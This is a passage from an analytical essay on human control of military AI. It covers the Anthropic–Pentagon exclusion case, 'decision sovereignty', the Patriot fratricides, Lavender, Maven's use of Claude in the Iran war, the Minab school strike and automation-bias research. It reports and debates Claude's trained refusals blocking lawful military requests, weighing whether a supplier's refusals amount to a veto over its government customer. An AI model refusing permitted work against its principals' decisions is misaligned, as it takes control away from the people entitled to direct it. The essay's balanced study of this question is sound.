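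The Pentagon may therefore still exclude Anthropic from its contracts under the 2018 act, and it had set itself a deadline of 30 September for ending all work with the company. The wider measures that Lin blocked remain blocked. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. News outlets had reported no decision by early December 2026.

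### A company's veto or a check on the government?

On one reading, a private company was overruling an elected government. Voters did not choose Amodei, and an officer in the middle of an operation cannot appeal a refusal trained into a model. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful uses of something the military depends on. If civilians have the right to overrule their generals even when the civilians are mistaken, they presumably have the same right over their contractors.

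Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, so the disagreement is about companies that sell to the Pentagon on conditions. A condition works as a veto only if the customer can't find a good substitute in time. The Pentagon gave itself about seven months to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests that it could find one eventually. But a commander whose system refuses an urgent request can't wait that long, so the objection to conditions is much stronger for a model already used in operations than for one the Pentagon is considering buying.

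It is unclear how often Anthropic's limits got in the military's way. The company said it had never objected to a particular military operation, but the D.C. Circuit relied on a statement by Anthropic that a potential operation would violate its terms. Both could be true if that operation was only hypothetical. The court also cited refusals, which Anthropic had resolved.

On the other reading, Anthropic was a check on a government that wanted no limits beyond the law as its own lawyers interpret it. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Its supporters in the California case do not usually share a cause. The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute and the technology industry group Chamber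 of Progress all joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

A supplier's refusal can stop an abuse, as a soldier's can, but it is in some ways the weaker check because the government can buy from a competitor with fewer scruples. A company must also be able to afford to refuse. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, yet it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A small company with one large customer would probably have signed.

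Kuehn and his co-authors would not count civilian authority as institutionalised if it depended on personal rapport with the generals. By the same standard, a limit is not institutionalised if it depends on one chief executive's convictions, since his successor could drop it. If Congress wrote the two limits into law, elected representatives would have set them, and neither the Pentagon nor a supplier could waive them alone. That would answer many of each side's objections, although the Pentagon might still dislike the limits themselves.

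In this dispute a company used a contract to limit the state, the reverse of Johansen and Kruck's account, in which the state uses contracts to control companies. Hegseth had substantive control over whether to buy Claude, because his decision changed what happened. He had much less control over what the model would do as long as his department relied on it.

### Keeping the final approval and losing the rest

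Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, use the dispute to argue that a state can keep the final approval of every action and still lose control of the decision. They define "decision sovereignty" as a state's control over six parts of an AI-supported process:

| Part of the process | What the state must control |
|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions |
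| Routing | Which model or reviewer handles each task, and what happens if one fails |
| Version | When to replace a model, keep it unchanged or return to an older one |
| Constraints | What the system refuses to do and when it refers a case upwards |
| Audit | Records of what the system did and why |
| Action | Final approval, above all for the use of force |

Suppose an officer has half an hour for each name, a detailed file and the power to refuse. She controls whether to act on each name, but an update from her software supplier has changed which names reach her. The software also does not summarise certain intercepted messages, which leaves gaps in her file, and only the supplier's engineers can find out why. She decides each case carefully, but the supplier's decisions have shaped which cases she sees and what she reads about them.

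Wei and Shu list five ways a supplier can have this effect without intending harm. It can build its own policies into the model, change the model through updates, threaten to withdraw it, or keep the records that would explain its behaviour. More slowly, officers and purchasers can also come to expect whatever the dominant product happens to do well.

Their remedy is to treat every commercial model as a replaceable part. A state-owned software layer would send tasks to one or more models, put the answers into a common format, apply the state's rules, require human approval and log everything. They suggest that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. Poland could ask this about Maven before the contract's fifth year.

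The paper argues for its proposal without testing it, and it promotes a proprietary design, the "Energetic Paradigm", whose workings it keeps secret. Replacing a model is also harder than it sounds. A score of 87 from one model may not mean the same as an 87 from another, so the armed forces would have to repeat their tests and reset their cut-offs. Refusals trained into a model remain however good the surrounding software is. A government that wants to own that software also needs engineers who understand it, and Johansen and Kruck describe how hard the Pentagon found it to attract them.

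Decision sovereignty also leaves largely open who within the state should hold the power. If the armed forces could change the refusal rules without telling parliament, the country would have full decision sovereignty but poor civilian control. It would also be sovereign if a single minister could remove every limit on surveillance. An assessor therefore needs to identify which office controls each of the six parts and who can overrule it.

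### Power outside the armed forces

The law professor and former Pentagon official Rosa Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, doubts that civilian control of the military is still the right thing to worry about. Scholars focused on it because armies had a near monopoly on large-scale coercion. Cyberattacks, disinformation and control of vital networks now give similar power to companies, small groups and even individuals. Elon Musk declined to provide his Starlink satellite service in Crimea to support a planned Ukrainian attack, and the American army relies on the same network for command and control.

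Brooks's most troubling example is civilian. In early 2025 Musk's Department of Government Efficiency took control of payroll, personnel and data systems across the federal government. With help from AI tools, it put thousands of employees on leave and froze billions of dollars in spending. Agencies that had resisted Trump in his first term complied quickly. Trump also dismissed several senior military officers that year. Brooks was alarmed that civilians were now "most assuredly controlling the military".

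The objection is a serious problem for any method that asks only whether civilians prevail over officers. It is less of a problem for a method that asks who has the last word on each decision, because the answer can be Musk, a supplier or an office in the White House. Under that method, the Crimean case is one where a supplier decided which uses to permit. But Brooks's example of 2025 shows that having an elected official at the top of the chain is not enough. The assessor also has to ask whether a court, a legislature or an independent auditor could find out what that official did and reverse it. Project Meridian is a fair test, since one of its leaders sells satellite services to the Pentagon and another founded a company that sells weapons to the Pentagon.

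Lindsay also argues that military AI depends on institutions that war tends to break down. Commercial AI works well where companies have plenty of representative data, stable rules and broad agreement about what they want. In war, opponents hide and deceive, and even people on the same side disagree about aims. To succeed, machine learning also needs the thing it learns about to change slowly, yet the usual argument for military AI is that it will speed up war. Lindsay therefore expects AI to work best on stable, well-defined problems such as logistics and administration, and armies that adopt it to need more bureaucracy.

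He was writing in 2023, and models have improved greatly since then. But someone must still decide how many mistaken strikes are acceptable, and better prediction doesn't stop an enemy from changing his behaviour. Lindsay recalls the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme because nobody could test its software under realistic conditions. Parnas pointed out that military software becomes reliable only through repairs in the field. Programmers flew out to navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers.

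The need for field repair makes decision sovereignty harder to achieve. A state that freezes a model's version is safe from unwelcome updates, but the model goes out of date as the enemy adapts. If militia members stop using the phones that gave them away, a system trained on last spring's records may keep flagging people, including teachers, whose phone use resembles the fighters' old habits. Somebody has to notice the change, decide whether the system is still fit for use, and either repair it or call in the supplier. The analysts who check the flagged names against other evidence are best placed to notice.

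## Does a person who approves each strike really decide?

An analyst can tell that a system is flagging the wrong people only by checking its list against other information. But when armed forces promise human control, they usually point to the person who approves each strike later in the process, and that person may see little except the list. Automation bias makes this more dangerous, because people tend to accept a machine's output even when they could check it. Psychologists call the resulting mistake an error of omission when someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and an error of commission when someone follows the machine's wrong advice although better evidence is available.

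### Patriot crews in 2003

On 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Patriot's software had wrongly classified both aircraft as enemy missiles.

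The British Ministry of Defence published its findings on the Tornado in 2004. The system showed the aircraft as an anti-radar missile heading towards the battery, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the air traffic, and the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft once its course changed.

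The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, came to a similar view in 2005. It described a largely automatic procedure and operators who had learned to trust the software. This approach suited the heavy missile attacks that Patriot's designers expected. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while the enemy fired only a handful of ballistic missiles, so almost everything on the crews' screens was friendly. The board recommended giving operators a larger part in the decision to fire.

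Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the navy pilot's death in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado was shot down, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" in order to prepare for a possible launch. The system was still in automatic mode and fired at once. On this account, nobody ordered the shot, and the crew gave up their power to withhold fire in a step they meant only as preparation.

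Patriot crews came to trust a system that did not use opaque machine learning. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, notes that older systems of this kind run on fixed rules, so engineers can trace afterwards why one produced a given output. The crew that fired on the Tornado could not have traced Patriot's output in a minute.

### Twenty seconds a name in Gaza

The best-known claims about rubber-stamping come from Israel's war in Gaza, and they rest mostly on anonymous testimony. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said a system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and that in the first weeks it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. By their account, the army approved its wide use after officers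 checked a sample of several hundred names and judged the system right about 90 per cent of the time.

One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each name and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women. This check would catch the mistake if a fighter had given his phone to his sister, but not if he had given it to his brother.

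The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine independently whether each target met the legal criteria. The two accounts differ on what the software did but may differ less on the review, because an army can require an independent examination while its officers spend twenty seconds on it. Nobody outside the army has been able to compare this requirement with the army's records.

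The 10 per cent error rate is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Officers measured it by checking a sample against their own judgement, so the result depends on whom they counted as militants. One of Abraham's sources said that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run security ministry, whom he didn't regard as fighters. If the system learned to flag such people, checkers who used the same broad definition would count them as correct identifications.

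### AI in the war with Iran

In February 2024, the American military said publicly for the first time that machine learning had helped identify the targets of particular strikes, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties. The United States had just struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said computer vision from Project Maven had helped find them. The Iraqi government said the strikes had hit civilian sites as well as its own security forces.

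By the start of the war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Project Maven had grown from an image-recognition programme into Palantir's Maven Smart System. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its use in Iran at a Palantir conference in March. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system combined radar signals, imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to hit a target, and proposed how to attack it and with which munitions.

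Maven can also suggest targets and help staff rank them. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it condenses hours or days of planning into minutes and uses Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The similar figures don't show that the targets were the same. Albergotti's sources said AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets, whereas fixed sites came from a list the military had built over decades.

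Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to strike and when. His statement establishes formal control, because it covers who may decide but not what reviewers saw or how long they had. Many people worked in parallel and had reviewed most fixed targets before the war, so although a thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, that is not the time each reviewer spent.

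Maven's accuracy also matters. Air Force Times reports that it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its rate was below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they may not describe the software of 2026. They also measure object recognition in images, which is a different skill from judging whether a building is a lawful target.

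### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that the attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, and calls it the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children.

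President Trump told reporters on 7 March that Iran was responsible for the strike, without giving evidence. The next day the open-source investigators Bellingcat said they had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking beside the school. ProPublica reported that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. An American official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than four months after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted the blame nor published any findings.

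The Minab school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area had appeared by 2017. American databases still listed the site as a military facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting on the Pentagon's internal investigation.

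So the original error was human and years old, but it remains uncertain whether AI made people less likely to catch it. Officials familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed cuts to the staff who worked on protecting civilians, and the order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports Palantir's reply that it is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. A source told Bloomberg that after the attack Palantir built tools to re-examine old intelligence and find reasons to disqualify a target.

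Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officials, had given a different explanation in March. They said that human analysts had missed the changes in the images and public information about the school, or had failed to put it in the targeting database. Reviewers would normally have rechecked the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for computer vision to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti concluded that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even a web search could have revealed the school.

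These explanations are compatible. Staff may have assumed that the software had already compared the images, when it does so only on request. In that case, AI contributed to the strike through staff's mistaken belief about it, even if every program worked as intended. Bloomberg's account is more recent and its sources know more about the investigation, but both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and Central Command and Palantir both have an interest in where the blame falls. No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school or decided to attack it.

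The approval at Minab fails the test of substantive control because the reviewers did not know the site was a school. Military experts told Albergotti that a site identified as a school would have come off the target list, so an informed refusal would have saved the children. The information was available in a colleague's note, commercial satellite images and business listings. Finding it required someone to compare the record with the place, which took no understanding of neural networks, but the people who could have done so may have thought the comparison was the machine's job.

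### The hearing of 16 September

At a September hearing on military AI held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. They also warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

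The official notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch also campaign for a treaty restricting autonomous weapons, as Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* describes. The testimony was therefore informed criticism from outside and could not establish what the people who approved the strikes on Iran had seen.

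The Pentagon's own investigation might answer this question. A general outside Central Command took it over and submitted a first version in April, which Central Command has held since, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent. In October, sources said that advisers to Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said that the investigation was still going on. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it, but the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon calls the investigation unfinished.

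### Experiments on automation bias

Wartime cases seldom show what a reviewer would have done without the machine. Experiments can show this, although the people in them risk nothing. In a study published in 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had university students monitor gauges while flying a simulated aircraft. Some had an automated aid that was usually right but sometimes failed, and the researchers told them the gauges were always accurate. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases, although the gauges contradicted it.

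The same researchers later found that people made fewer of these errors when told they would have to account for their overall performance or their accuracy. Adding a second crew member did not reduce the errors, so armies that rely on two signatures may not prevent them either.

Two newer studies, published by Colin Holbrook and colleagues in 2024, come closer to targeting. Across both studies, 558 participants saw a rapid series of images marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, decided whether it showed enemies or civilians, and chose whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their decision in 58 per cent of cases in the first study and 67 per cent in the second, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about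 50. The participants were not soldiers and had no other source to consult, so the studies show that unsure people defer readily, but not that a trained analyst with a file would.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who defers most to AI. In a survey experiment published in 2024, they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. One short course on AI might therefore shift military officers from distrusting it to relying on it too much. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show that training would change any one person's reliance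 in this way.

Distrust also causes errors. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing the algorithm do better. In 1988, crew members of the American cruiser *Vincennes* disregarded accurate data when the ship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but some of the crew, who believed they were under attack, reported that it was descending towards them.

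Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 review and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone (by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect by the usual standard). Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. In the 2024 figures, analysts were much better than Maven at recognising objects, so their judgement could improve the result if they formed it before seeing Maven's answer or could at least go back to the images.

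### Why approval becomes routine

Four conditions can turn a reviewer into a stamp, and each would survive even if the system were perfectly transparent.

The first is too little time. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide would have gained little from a full account of the software's reasoning, because reading it would have used up the minute. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and a waiver for commanders. That minimum is very low, given that the officers who described Lavender took about 20 seconds. The exception for urgent defence would probably cover Patriot.

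The number of decisions is a separate problem, although it often causes the shortage of time. Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 names. At twenty seconds each, one officer could approve them all in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour each, the work would take 18,500 hours, more than nine years of full-time work for one person. Commanders who want half an hour for each name must hire many more analysts or accept fewer strikes. Better software does not change that choice, and clearer explanations may make it harder if they take longer to read.

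A reviewer may also have no independent evidence. If her file comes from the same database as the recommendation, reading it carefully won't reveal an error in that database. A transparent system could show that the entry for a building was ten years old, which at Minab might have led a reviewer to question it, but it could not show her what was there now. For that she would need a recent image, a source who knew the town or an analyst whose notes reached her, and the armed forces have to supply these whether or not she understands the software. It is also unclear how much an explanation helps a reviewer who has nothing to compare it with.

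The last condition concerns what happens to a reviewer who refuses. Some of Abraham's sources described superiors who kept demanding more targets. In the formula for a commander's cut-off, w / (m + w), w is the harm of a mistaken killing and m is the harm of missing a fighter, but a reviewer may replace both with the risk to her own career. If she expects an equally severe reprimand for refusing a valid target and for approving a wrong one, her cut-off is 0.5. But if her superiors question every refusal and investigate only one mistaken strike in ten, w falls to a tenth of m and the cut-off drops to 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.09. Even if an accurate system showed her that a target had only a 10 per cent chance of being valid, that would be above her cut-off, and she would still have a reason to approve the strike.

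Accountability has been found to reduce automation bias, which suggests that reviewers should have to justify some of their approvals as well as their refusals. A reviewer who must justify only refusals has an incentive to agree with the machine. Commanders could review a random sample of approvals each week and ask what evidence, apart from the machine's recommendation, supported each one. This would not help a reviewer who had neither the time nor the evidence to answer, so the military would first need more analysts and better sources.

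More time alone does not solve the problem either. The reviewers of the Minab target may have had a day or two to check it, yet the outdated entry remained.

### Mistakes without AI

These conditions can also arise without a computer. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, where he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they were shooting at other Rangers, two of whom were wounded. Every report he heard indicated an enemy approach, and he had no separate source to check them against.

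The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 is a close precedent for Minab. The CIA meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency and used old maps to locate it. The embassy had moved to the site in 1996, but the databases that should have protected it still listed its previous address. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead and killed three people. Officers made the mistakes at every stage without using AI.

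In August 2021, in Kabul, American analysts watched a white car for about eight hours before a drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The air force general who reviewed the strike blamed it partly on confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The analysts had time and only one target, but they had decided early what they were watching.

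Targeting was not reliably careful before AI, so removing AI would not make it careful, and some software could help. Ramos, who opposes letting machines make lethal decisions, thinks a system that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome for his platoon. A program that routinely checked the sites on target lists for new walls, playgrounds and business addresses would have had a fair chance of finding the school in Minab.

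AI changes how quickly a force can work through an old target list. Suppose one target in a hundred is out of date. An air campaign that strikes 50 targets a day will hit an outdated one about every two days, which gives commanders some chance to learn of the mistake and recheck the rest. At 1,000 targets a day, it will hit about ten on the first day, leaving much less time to recheck. Nobody outside the armed forces can say whether the real rate of mistakes is higher or lower with AI, because that would take a count of valid and mistaken strikes made with and without the software.

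## Is a right to override enough when the system's reasoning cannot be inspected?

Armed forces often answer worries about mistaken targets by pointing to the override, a person's power to reject, change or stop what a system recommends or does. This answer is weaker when the system is opaque, meaning that operators can see its output but not the reasoning behind it. They can still disagree with a recommendation, but they cannot check how the system reached it for errors.

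The safeguards that Johnson (2026) proposes in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* include mandatory override mechanisms for decision-support systems, training, and ways of keeping people's trust at the right level. An override mechanism gives a reviewer the means to intervene. But according to a theory by Sterz and colleagues, which Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, an effective overseer must also know enough to recognise a risk, be in control of her own conduct (not exhausted, for instance) and want to do the job properly. These requirements are general and need some adapting to fit a targeting cell.

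### What an override needs

A reviewer of recommended targets needs evidence that does not come from the system, such as the satellite images that could have saved the school in Minab. A second program trained on the same data is a poor substitute. Agreement can also mislead people. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help. When an AI adviser confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take up correct advice in 64.5 per cent of cases.

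Looking at evidence takes time. In workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, participants had twenty minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about fifteen seconds per answer. They often tried to check them all, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

The reviewer must also be able to refuse without damaging her career, and her refusal must change what happens. Suppose a name she rejects returns to the list for the next shift. If each reviewer independently has a 70 per cent chance of rejecting a wrong name, the chance that three in a row reject it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. About two in three wrong names would be approved by the third review, even though every reviewer could reject them.

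Finally, the operator needs an alternative she can accept. Delaying an attack on a warehouse for a day while a drone watches it usually does little harm. But a ship's crew that stops its defences from firing at an apparent missile may die if the missile is real, so the crew will rarely use that power, even with good reason for doubt.

### What a reviewer adds

Suppose a system recommends 100 targets, and 10 of them are wrong. One reviewer sees only a name and a score, so she can only guess. She rejects one target in ten, which on average removes 1 of the 10 wrong targets and 9 of the 90 right ones. Another reviewer has independent evidence. On average, he also rejects 9 of the right targets, but he catches 7 of the wrong ones.

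| | No reviewer | Reviewer who guesses | Reviewer with independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets caught | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Right targets lost | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Targets approved | 100 | 90 | 84 |
| Wrong targets among those approved | 10 (10%) | 9 (10%) | 3 (3.6%) |

The guesser has used her override ten times, and the remaining list is exactly as unreliable as the one she received.

Whether each reviewer is worth having depends on the harms that determine the commander's cut-off. If w is the harm of a mistaken strike and m the harm of missing a valid target, the informed reviewer's refusals prevent 7w of harm and cause 9m. They are worthwhile if a mistaken strike is more than 9/7, or about 1.3, times as bad as a missed target. The guesser's refusals prevent only 1w and also cause 9m, so they are worthwhile only if a mistaken strike is more than nine times as bad. In that case, striking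 the whole list would do more harm (10w) than good (90m), and the commander should reject all of it rather than a tenth, so guessing is never the best policy.

Evidence helps only with the targets a reviewer has time to check. If the informed reviewer can check 40 of the 100 and the others go ahead by default, he catches about 3 wrong targets and about 7 get through.

If commanders save the reviewer's time by sending him only the targets with low confidence scores, he can catch only the errors that the system already marks as doubtful. Suppose that 3 of the 10 wrong targets have low scores and the other 7 score as high as the valid ones. He can then catch at most 3, because whatever misled the system about the other 7 also raised their scores. For example, if fighters often hire a particular taxi driver, his movements will match theirs, and the closer the match, the higher he scores. Even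 if the scores are perfectly calibrated, so that nine in ten people who score 90 are valid targets, they show how many mistakes to expect but not which people were wrongly identified.

Low confidence scores can help identify questions an AI model gets wrong, but people may still adopt its mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. Seeing the model's two leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and participants adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

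### Soldiers are opaque too

Commanders have always relied on people whose reasoning they cannot inspect. A platoon leader cannot see how a scout concluded that there are fighters behind a wall, yet nobody thinks she has lost control of him. If armies accept this in soldiers, requiring software to be transparent seems to hold machines to a standard that no army has ever met.

Much of modern military doctrine depends on such trust. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) describe "mission command", which has roots in the Prussian army and is now NATO's overall philosophy of command. The commander sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Australian doctrine adds that commanders and subordinates must trust each other, and that this trust must rest on competence at the task. Hepworth and colleagues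 answer "Yes and No" for several principles of mission command when considering whether machines can meet them, depending on the machine's abilities and its role beside people.

Their answer seems right, because the platoon leader knows a good deal about her scout without being able to inspect his reasoning. The two have had similar training and ordinary human lives before it, so she can guess when he is likely to make mistakes, perhaps in the dark or after two nights without sleep. A machine that learned from images may fail on a case that any recruit would find easy, and its commander has no such shared experience to help her predict which cases those will be.

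She can also ask the scout how many people he saw, and whether he saw weapons or assumed them. She can compare his answers with another scout's report, and he may volunteer that he is unsure. A program that only ranks phone records cannot answer such questions. A system built on a language model would reply fluently, but its stated reasoning is not a dependable record of how it reached its answer. People also misdescribe their own reasons, but the scout's account of what he saw can be useful even when his account of his reasoning is poor.

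A program may have a more extensive record to judge it by than a human scout does. An army can test the program on ten thousand past cases before relying on it and log every later recommendation, while a platoon leader may have met her scout only last month. But the program's record covers one version of the software in the conditions of those cases, whereas armies have long experience of judging how well a soldier's competence will carry over to a new place.

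Accountability affects the scout before he acts as well as afterwards. He may fear a court martial, and he probably does not want to kill a child, but a program has neither motive.

Comparing an opaque program to a human scout also overlooks the difference in scale. No army asks one scout to nominate a thousand targets a day. A quirk in his reasoning may endanger one patrol, and other soldiers may notice it, but a program with a comparable fault repeats it throughout its target list. Armies also limit what they entrust to people they do not yet know. A recruit starts with narrow tasks under supervision and gradually earns more freedom.

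The example of soldiers therefore shows that people can sometimes control an opaque system. It does not show that an override is enough, because a commander relies on much more than her right to overrule the scout. A machine with a long record at one narrow task, in stable conditions, comes closest to deserving the trust she places in the scout.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Developers can make systems explain their recommendations, which might partly replace the conversation between the platoon leader and her scout. An explanation helps a reviewer catch errors if it makes her more likely to reject wrong advice than right advice. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested this, although none of the results below comes from soldiers choosing targets.

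*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four versions of an AI adviser. With overall advice alone, people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice in 61.8 per cent of cases. This rose to 66.9 per cent when they also received separate advice for each type of input, together with written explanations. The increase came from agreeing more often with an adviser that was usually right, not from getting better at telling good advice from bad. When people overrode the advice, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one. By this ratio, they fell between the guesser in the invented example, who loses nine right targets for each error she catches, and the informed reviewer, who loses nine for every seven.

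Explanations can fail to protect people from wrong advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) asked working tutors and online recruits to make decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw it made more wrong decisions than people who saw no suggestion, whether it came as a bare label, as written reasoning or as highlighted text. With the label alone, tutors made the wrong decision in 66.0 per cent of these cases and online recruits in 75.5 per cent, so experience gave some protection. The study found no significant difference between tutors and recruits who saw only the written reasoning.

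*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study that found a similar problem in medicine. When 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, a biased AI system that explained its advice lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them notice the bias.

Other results are more encouraging. In the fact-checking experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations cited relevant passages of the evidence and described how they supported the AI's verdict. People who received these explanations were no more likely to rely on wrong advice than people who received none. The paper warns that a system could still mislead readers by quoting real evidence selectively. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies in which the best kind of help depended on the task. Among the kinds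 of help tested, explanations were associated with the highest rate of recovery from the AI's errors on one task and the lowest on another, called RAVEN, although the differences on RAVEN were not statistically significant.

People can also rely on AI too little. The teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to benefit from correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The study also found that the features that made people trust an explanation differed from those that predicted a correct answer.

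On this evidence, the most promising explanations give a reviewer something specific to check. "His movements resemble those of known fighters" does not, but if the explanation is "His phone was at this address on these four nights", she can find out what is at the address. She still needs time and a source outside the system, and she would also want to know where the phone was on the other nights. For the same reason, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* favours methods that verify a system's output over methods that explain it.

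### Control before launch

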